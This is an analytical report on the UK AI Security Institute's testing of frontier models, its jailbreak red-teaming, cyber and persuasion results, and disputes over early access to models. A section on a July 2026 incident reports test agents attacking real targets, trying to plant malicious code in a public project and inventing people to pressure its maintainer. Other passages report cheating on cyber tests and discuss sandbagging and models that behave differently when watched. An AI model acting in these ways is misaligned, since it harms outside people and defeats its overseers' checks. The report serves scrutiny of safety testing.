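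Dixon's £500 billion figure covers spending on AI in general, most of which has nothing to do with safety tests. A fairer comparison would be between AISI's budget and what one developer spends checking its own models for dangerous abilities. Still, the figure suggests that AISI cannot match the companies' spending and has to choose which models and risks to examine.

### What money buys a tester

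Expert staff are the hardest resource for a government tester to obtain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a congressional committee that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted the American centre to recruit them for "tours of duty", and said this would take resources. AISI already works this way. Staff below its senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A larger budget could raise that ceiling, but AISI would still depend on people willing to earn less for a few years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's most critical asset and warn against spreading them too thinly.

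Computing power matters to testers because one run of a test reveals little. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, so testers have to try many setups to find the best it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning and answers, partly to check whether it failed because a question was faulty. Attacks on safeguards also take many attempts. AISI's red team used an algorithm that sent one chatbot thousands of prompts before its safeguards failed.

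IFP expects that a set of tests, once built, can run for many years before it needs major changes. That looks optimistic given how fast models improve. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer shows which models are more dangerous, and the tester has to pay for a harder one.

Some tests, particularly those involving biological weapons or unpublished flaws in important computer systems, also need secure facilities and staff with security clearance. A private tester cannot easily buy these, which gives a government body an advantage. CEPA points out that national institutes can also draw on security information that the AI companies do not have.

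Funding does not give a tester the right to see a model. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading systems, however many specialists the institute hires. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a much larger organization that protects America's critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks later. That autumn, AISI's early access lapsed for 17 days after the White House asked companies to let American agencies review new models first.

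## Published tests: what the institute examines and what it has found

AISI's published work supports the part of premise 2 about testing. Its researchers have broken through the safeguards of every system they attacked, and OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences in response. But a test in which AISI finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that a model is safe. Also, in July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests tried to deceive real people.

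### How a test proceeds

AISI first has to agree access with the developer. At its simplest, access is a connection through which AISI sends tasks to a version of the model, sometimes before the public can use it. Some developers share much more. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) lists what the company provided that year: unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so it would not interrupt the testers.

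Versions without guardrails let AISI distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still contain a great deal of information about them, which anyone who gets past the refusals can obtain. AISI therefore measures a model's abilities and attacks its safeguards in separate tests.

Most of AISI's published work concerns biological and chemical misuse, cyber-attacks, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to do long tasks without human help. The autonomy tests include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. AISI also studies whether models can influence people's opinions and whether users become emotionally dependent on them.

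To measure an ability, AISI needs tasks and something to compare the results with, because a score of 60% could be alarming if experts get 40% and reassuring if they get 95%. The easiest tasks to run are questions that software can mark. In harder ones, a model writes a full laboratory procedure or works its way through a simulated computer network. In uplift studies, AISI gives one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compares how well they do. AISI normally repeats each task ten times for each model, since a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

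A hurried test will usually underestimate what a model can do. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a leading model, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Criminals may have months to make similar improvements after a model is released.

Red-teaming comes next. The testers pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or disguising requests that makes a model answer what its developer trained it to refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one.

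AISI then reports what it found, the developer tries to fix it, and AISI attacks again. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, this work is meant to inform governments about the risks and help developers improve their security. The developer decides what to fix, because AISI cannot order repairs.

Test results may be published before or after a model's release, or not at all. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model for a limited period and, according to NIST, gave OpenAI their findings before the model's public release. Developers publish some results themselves. OpenAI included a section on AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards in the system card for GPT-5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model in April 2026. AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, and The New York Times reported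 that it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

### Inspect

AISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, software it released free to the public in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts, one of which is a dataset. In an example from AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, the dataset is a list of short stories and correct answers. In one story, Noah leaves a patio and Hannah then moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater. The right answer is the pantry, because she put it there.

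The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. It may just ask the question, or it may have the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticize its own answer. For an agent, the solver can also supply tools and allow many steps. The scorer marks the result by matching text or by having another AI model judge it. Inspect logs each attempt for researchers to read.

The same test can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many other developers, which makes comparisons fairer. It can also run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps model-written code away from other systems. Outsiders can check the software for errors and use it for their own tests.

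AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, but not the biology and chemistry questions behind its main results, so outside scientists cannot repeat those tests. CEPA therefore goes too far in writing that AISI publishes its methods and findings on Inspect instead of keeping them proprietary. AISI has good reasons to keep the questions private, since they could help an attacker and developers could train their models on them. Some of the marking also depends on AI judges, and AISI acknowledges that checking their reliability is still a significant part of its work.

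### Fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented repairs began in May 2025, when AISI started attacking the defences against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent (released that July) and GPT-5 (released that August). The teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again, so each version could be compared with the one before.

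AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by changing how it enforced its policies. It also retrained some of the classifiers, the filters that sort dangerous messages from harmless ones. By the end, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many alarms in the process that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account.

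The evidence supports the conclusion that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses and that OpenAI's safeguards were considerably stronger by the end of the work. CEPA goes further, writing that all the weaknesses would have let users develop biological weapons and that OpenAI fixed every one before GPT-5's release. OpenAI claimed neither. It wrote that "some" reports led to each type of fix, and it gave no dates for the repairs. A jailbreak also gives a user only answers, which may be wrong, or useless to someone without laboratory skills.

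AISI and the American centre also attacked several versions of Anthropic's filters before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found further weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one universal jailbreak led it to redesign its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. The company credits "government red-teamers" jointly, so readers cannot tell how much of the work AISI did.

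Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, counted dozens of vulnerabilities from the work with both companies. The companies have an incentive to present such episodes favourably, because fixing weaknesses is good publicity for their products. Still, they had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own defences, and a company would be unlikely to take on the expense of redesigning a safeguard just for a blog post.

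### Two years of results

AISI gathered its results in the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. That total includes models that AISI examined after release, although people often treat it as a measure of pre-deployment testing. AISI received access before release only "in some cases".

The table gives some of the main results. Percentages comparing models with experts are relative to the experts' score. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, for example, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%.

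| Ability | Comparison | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering open-ended biology questions | People with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% | Worse than experts in 2022 | Up to 60% better than experts |
| Solving problems in biology experiments | Experts, who scored 44% | First model ahead of experts in mid-2024 | Almost 90% better than experts |
| Cyber tasks for someone early in a career | Earlier models | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% success |
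| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Earlier models | Under 5% success in late 2023 | Over 40% success |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Earlier models | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% success |

A high score on questions does not show that a model would help someone in a laboratory, so AISI also asked non-experts to write a procedure for a difficult virology task. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the AI group had. AISI checked selected procedures in a laboratory.

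AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. A publicly known attack broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes, but a model released six months later took AISI's experts more than seven hours to jailbreak, roughly 40 times as long. AISI concluded that safeguards against biological misuse had improved at some companies.

AISI didn't name the models, which makes the comparison less informative. If they came from different companies, part of the difference might reflect how much each company put into defence rather than progress over six months. AISI found large differences between models released at about the same time. It also found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A company can therefore release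 a much more capable model with safeguards no better than the last one's.

Anonymity may help AISI keep the companies' cooperation, but it makes the results less useful for public oversight. A hospital or bank choosing between AI products cannot learn from the Trends Report which one's safeguards testers broke in 10 minutes. Readers also cannot match most of the report's findings to particular fixes. In 2026 AISI named models more often, especially in its cyber work.

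### Cyber tests in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. AISI published its own results six days later in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

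AISI also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself.

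OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and with six, it runs from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. The newer model's completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because no earlier model had completed it in AISI's tests.

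In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, though the institute did not know whether their results marked a new, faster trend.

Both simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company. They had no staff watching for intruders and little defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. However, Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing, so an attacker who could afford more computing might achieve more with it.

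In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. A model that obtains the hidden text by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, so cheating could make models look more skilled than they are. The institute uses an automated monitor to find such cases, but the monitor may miss some, so the institute treats its counts as minimums.

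Anthropic had already decided to hold Mythos back, so AISI's test did not prompt that decision. The test gave outsiders a check on Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous, which also advertised the model's power. AISI confirmed the danger and described its limits more credibly than Anthropic could have. It used the results to urge organizations to install security updates and restrict access to their systems. It also began planning simulations with active defenders, because undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

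### The persuasion study

AISI's persuasion research with Oxford researchers uses a more demanding comparison than most of its tests. The researchers had already found that AI was better than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters at changing attitudes in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) also compares AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

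The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. AI shifted them by nearly 13 points, a difference of 5.9 (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). In a further experiment with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations to charity. This experiment was useful because people may tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without acting any differently.

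The written format probably favoured AI, since canvassers normally rely on their voice and manner as well as their words. Nineteen people from one firm are also a small sample of the profession. But much persuasion now happens in text, and 10,000 conversations is far more experience than most human opponents in such studies have.

An earlier AISI study, with more than 76,000 participants, found that techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This finding does not show that chatbots have misled voters. In another AISI experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned as much as people who searched the internet, and both groups became less likely to believe false claims.

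No developer appears to have changed a model because of the June study. A jailbreak is a specific fault that a company can fix and retest, but persuasiveness comes partly from skills that users want, such as explaining things clearly. The study is more useful to governments and election authorities that need to know how effective an AI campaign might be.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent that was supposed to attack a simulated network had gone after real targets instead. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. A human reviewer recognized the code as malicious and rejected it.

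AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so these rates do not apply to the models that the public can use. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

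The result was valuable as research because AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way without being instructed to. AISI itself disclosed the incident, including its own mistakes, and told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing.

The mistakes were serious, though. Some instructions wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within the rules. AISI's monitoring could detect suspicious traffic but did not follow the agents' actions in real time. The behaviour began on 25 July. The alert came three days later, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

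A week before the alert, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the case of another misconfigured and impossible test, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI therefore already knew that an impossible task could lead a model onto the open internet. It later admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider its view that internet access was an acceptable risk.

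AISI now requires researchers to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing live monitoring, checking that tasks have a legitimate solution, and searching older tests for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by METR. In research prompted by the incident, AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted the same kind of unauthorized attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On 1 October AISI described its security changes and acknowledged that work remained.

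The incident counts more against AISI's operational care than against its scientific skill. A watchdog that tests dangerous models with their filters off needs both, because a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test.

### What a clean result is worth

A single successful attack by AISI proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but proving that a model has none is much harder. If a model fails with some unknown probability *p* each time someone uses it, the chance that testers see no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

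Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the value of *p* that would give a clean result a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. The testers would need three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one failure in a million. Ten clean trials, AISI's usual number for one task, leave a possible failure rate of up to about 26%, using the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* for so few trials. AISI can pool results from many tasks, but only to the extent that they test the same thing.

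AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and found no model reasoning openly about doing so. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 0.11%, or one run in 900, for the rate of sandbagging. This limit holds only if the records were independent, the monitor would have caught every case, and a sandbagging model would have written down its intention. If the monitor caught only half the cases, the limit would double.

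In practice, trials are often not independent. During the July incident, one agent left messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the later runs depended partly on the earlier ones. Twenty nearly identical questions are not independent either, because a model that gets one right will probably get most of them right.

The other assumption, that trials resemble later use, fails when there are attackers. A tester can try to sample the wide mixture of requests that ordinary users send, but attackers choose their requests to cause a failure. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so they may need far fewer attempts. Once they find a universal jailbreak, they can reuse and share it, so a failure that was rare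 among ordinary requests becomes common.

For that reason, AISI's measurements of how long experts take to break a safeguard are more useful than a percentage of clean trials. They still have limits. AISI's testers often have inside information that makes them faster than a criminal would be, but after a model is released, thousands of people may attack it for as long as it remains in use. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle to one amateur but a minor one to a well-funded group.

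The model that AISI tests may also differ from the one people use. Developers change models after release, and the version AISI receives may have different safeguards. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and can remove its safeguards entirely with little effort.

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, examines how advances in capability could make models harder for people to oversee.

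### Outside assessments

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that studies data and AI, credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, as MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute also criticized AISI's dependence on the companies' cooperation and called for a regulator. Its praise carries more weight than the companies' own, because a critic of the whole arrangement has little reason to flatter the people who do the testing.

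In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that evaluations were useful but could not establish on their own that an AI product was safe, UKAuthority reported. AISI has become much better at testing since then, but tests alone still cannot establish safety, as the 3/*n* rule shows.

The Economist called Britain "the closest the world has to an AI safety inspector" in a headline that the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* cites. The phrase only compares Britain with other countries, so AISI could lead them all and still fall short of being an inspector. The headline was published no later than February 2026, before the July incident.

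Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute owed its success to early political support, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Bradley is not a neutral judge, but was sceptical that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

All these assessments depend largely on what AISI and the companies have chosen to reveal. Confidential findings might include dangerous weaknesses that AISI caught in time, or weaknesses that a developer did not fix. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the total of more than 30 models tested doesn't show what the tests found.

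No one can count the attacks that AISI's work prevented. If a repaired safeguard stops a would-be poisoner, the only trace may be a refused request, and OpenAI's or Anthropic's own staff might have found the same weakness a week later. A fair estimate of AISI's effect would compare similar models that did and did not go through its tests, but the companies that share most with AISI are probably also the most careful about safety.

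## The record of access: when companies did and did not share models

Until September 2026, companies gave AISI early access to most of the models whose access history is known. That month, Anthropic left AISI out of testing Claude Mythos 5.1. The most likely cause was a White House request, which reportedly also covered other new models that month. The White House dropped the request in October. Premise 4, that companies will keep giving AISI their models, therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

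### How voluntary access arose

AISI's access began with the companies' promise at Bletchley Park. In May 2024, shortly before a second summit in Seoul, Britain announced that the institute would open an office in San Francisco, as NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* reported. The office put some of its staff near OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cooperation it needed.

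By the summer of 2026 AISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to Sandle, a Reuters journalist. Narayan told Sandle that AISI had received early access to almost every frontier model.

AISI's Trends Report claimed early access only "in some cases", but Narayan's statement could still be true, because many of the systems the report covers may never have been at the frontier. Only a list of models with the dates of access would show whether it is.

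### What access can mean

A company can grant one kind of access while withholding another. Anyone with an account can use a publicly released model, so AISI can always test that version after release, but safeguards may hide what the model can do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when users ask Fable 5 about certain risky topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A tester who used the public version to measure Fable 5's hacking skills could end up measuring Opus 4.8.

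AISI avoided that problem in its July cyber tests because Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internal documents, such as the misuse policy OpenAI shared in 2025, also help testers by showing which defences the developer relies on.

The length of access also matters. AISI had about two months with prototypes of ChatGPT Agent's safeguards before OpenAI released the product in July 2025. Some attacks take much less time than that, though measuring a model's abilities is slower. The New York Times reported that AISI's red team took about six hours in the spring of 2026 to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A developer that hands over a model the day before release has technically allowed pre-deployment testing, but AISI has little time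 to find a serious problem and the developer has almost none to fix it.

### The June 2026 restriction

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Within about a week, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. Such controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to other countries or to foreign citizens.

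The House of Lords discussed the order on 16 June. According to the Lords record, a minister said AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before their release. A peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw the models from anyone who was not a US citizen. Another peer objected that American companies had lost access too, and the minister agreed that the models were unavailable worldwide.

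These accounts are consistent if the order covered foreigners and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone, which the reporting supports. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the June restrictions as essentially a ban on foreign users. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself revoked access because of the directive. The company may have had no quick way to check its users' nationality. So the first peer was right about whom the order targeted, although that peer is the only source for the 90-minute deadline.

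*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had raised concerns that users could get around the models' guardrails. A third peer told the Lords that AISI had found such weaknesses before the launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but did not address the complaint.

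iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security leaders called for the restrictions to be removed because the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. Access returned over the summer, and AISI was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests by 25 July. Nobody in the Lords said whether the order had cut off AISI, but a ban on foreign nationals would seem to cover British civil servants.

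The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, Axios reported.

Officially, all this was voluntary. An executive order Trump signed in June let companies choose to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. Later that month, OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. A White House official told Quartz (2026) that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". But a rival had just pulled its best models because of a legal order, so OpenAI had a strong reason to treat a request as more than advice.

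### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted users working in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

By 9 September, eight days before the King's meeting, the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing. Jones writes that it was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before releasing a model. Kelly adds that similar American organizations did get access.

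Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organizations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It did not explain why AISI was not among them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company also did not link the decision to AISI's report on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 had behaved badly. The British government did not explain the exclusion either. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

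An American explanation emerged on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

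Two days before *Politico*'s story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) interpreted the request as covering these models too, though neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

The official's claim of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to models. AISI saw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch. According to Jones, it also tested GPT-6 Astra the week OpenAI released it in early September. The claim could still be true if American testers had finished with those models early enough for AISI to test them when it did. A rule that the United States goes first might delay AISI's testing by a few days or prevent it from testing before release at all, depending on how soon the launch follows the American review.

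On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that AISI had regained early access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

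Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between *Politico*'s report and *The Telegraph*'s. The gap was longer for Anthropic, which had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access 40 days before the reversal.

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets in July, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) refers readers to Anthropic's analysis. This is good evidence that their working relationship survived, but the investigations concerned a model AISI already had, so they don't show that Anthropic has resumed sharing models before release. It is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

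*Mint* published its September column after the King's meeting, when the Mythos 5.1 story was already public. It is not known whether the columnist discussed that story. If not, the column omitted the best recent evidence against its conclusion.

### Releases from 2025 to November 2026

The table lists these cases alongside other major releases. For entries marked "Unknown", AISI may have tested the model without publicity, so the label does not mean that the company refused.

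| Release | Model | Developer | Did AISI test it before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May and August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes, the safeguards | Anthropic's 2025 account |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | Yes, the safeguards | OpenAI's 2025 account |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Yes, the safeguards | OpenAI's 2025 account |
| April 2026 (limited) | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Unknown; AISI published results six days after the announcement | AISI's evaluation |
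| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Probably; the system card covers AISI's tests of its cyber safeguards | OpenAI's system card |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Yes | Lords record |
| Summer 2026 (limited at first) | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | Unknown; AISI was testing one version, Sol, in July | AISI's incident report |
| 1 September 2026 (limited) | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No | Jones; Kelly |
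| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Unknown | None |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Probably; AISI tested it in the week of release | Jones |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly not | Kelly |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly not | Kelly |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Unknown | None |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Unknown | None |

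The two November models matter most for premise 4, because they were the first flagship releases from Anthropic and OpenAI after the White House changed its mind. If AISI tested both before release, the September lapse looks temporary. If it tested neither, the companies did not use the permission that *The Telegraph* reported.

The table is incomplete. It has no releases between August 2025 and April 2026 and none from Google, although Google has a voluntary agreement with AISI. The cases are also not a random sample. Companies and AISI like to publicize successful cooperation, and newspapers report refusals, so an uneventful test or a model that AISI quietly missed may leave no public record. The share of rows marked "yes" is therefore not a reliable measure of how often AISI got access.

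The refusal to share Mythos 5.1 disproves the claim that companies always share their models, but one case doesn't show how often they will refuse in future. Past cooperation is limited evidence too. Even if AISI had received early access to 30 models in a row, the 3/*n* rule would still allow a refusal rate of up to about 10%. The rule also assumes that each decision is independent. The White House request broke that assumption, because one office could affect several companies' models at once.

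### Why access lapsed

The reports about Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models made it much harder to call Mythos 5.1 a single lapse, because they suggest a policy that would have kept affecting new models until somebody changed it. On 9 September, a defender of the column could still reasonably have called it a single lapse. Anthropic had not bypassed AISI before, only vetted users could get the model, and the White House reportedly relented within six weeks. IBTimes UK also reported that other companies were still giving AISI early access.

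Pressure from the US government explains more of the evidence. An American official described the policy, a British official confirmed the request, and Anthropic's announcement tied wider access to talks with Washington. The dates leave some doubt, because Butcher writes that the White House gave its order in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the model launched on 1 September. Either the White House had made its wishes known earlier, or Anthropic, which had reason to be cautious after its experience in June, acted before it was asked.

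Anthropic may instead have been punishing AISI for embarrassing it, though only the timing supports this theory. The institute published its report on the July incident on 4 August, four weeks before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the institute's involvement. But the White House made the same request of OpenAI, and Anthropic later published its own detailed account of its model's misconduct.

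In an article of 18 September, Martha Dacombe offered a broader explanation, calling AISI's early access "a system of patronage" that depended on the goodwill of the American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. *Politico*'s report six days later bore out that suspicion. Dacombe also asked whether having no access to the most advanced models might become normal for Britain. The October reversal makes that look too pessimistic, but patronage is still a fair description of an arrangement that a minister had to lobby to restore.

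*Mint* had published a warning about companies' goodwill in December 2025, nine months before its September column. In *Soft-pedalling AI regulation is like playing with fire*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2025) interviewed Sunak and suggested that companies which had volunteered for testing might change their minds. "So far we haven't reached that point, which is positive," Sunak replied. Olson asked what would happen when companies did change their minds.

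Olson and Sunak discussed companies losing interest in cooperation, but not pressure from a government. The Mythos 5.1 case partly answers their question. In September a government put pressure on companies that may have been quite willing to continue cooperating. Diplomacy followed and appears to have worked within weeks. Even a law compelling access might have left Anthropic caught between two governments.

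US pressure and the weakness of goodwill together explain Anthropic's decision. Washington made the request, and Anthropic could comply without breaking any obligation in Britain because AISI's access was voluntary. Premise 4 is more defensible if it claims only that leading American companies will usually share their models with AISI as long as their own government does not object. A watchdog needs much more than that, because the models most likely to worry Washington are also the ones AISI most needs to test.

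Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should develop work that does not depend on it. They suggest that it help British testing firms, with its Inspect software as a common standard, and do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. Most of this work would still be useful if a company released another model without warning, but the government could not use it to find out what that model could do.

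## Laws and parliamentary evidence: whether testing without legal powers is enough

Testing without legal powers is enough when a developer shares its model, accepts the findings and knows how to fix the fault. If any of these conditions is not met, AISI can do little except warn people. In the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees called for stronger laws, and ministers tabled a clause that would let them inspect AI companies. On 6 December the business secretary nevertheless argued against making independent tests compulsory.

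### Five separate powers

A government could give a watchdog any of five powers without giving it the rest:

- **Demanding a model** means making a developer hand it over, whether or not the developer wants to.
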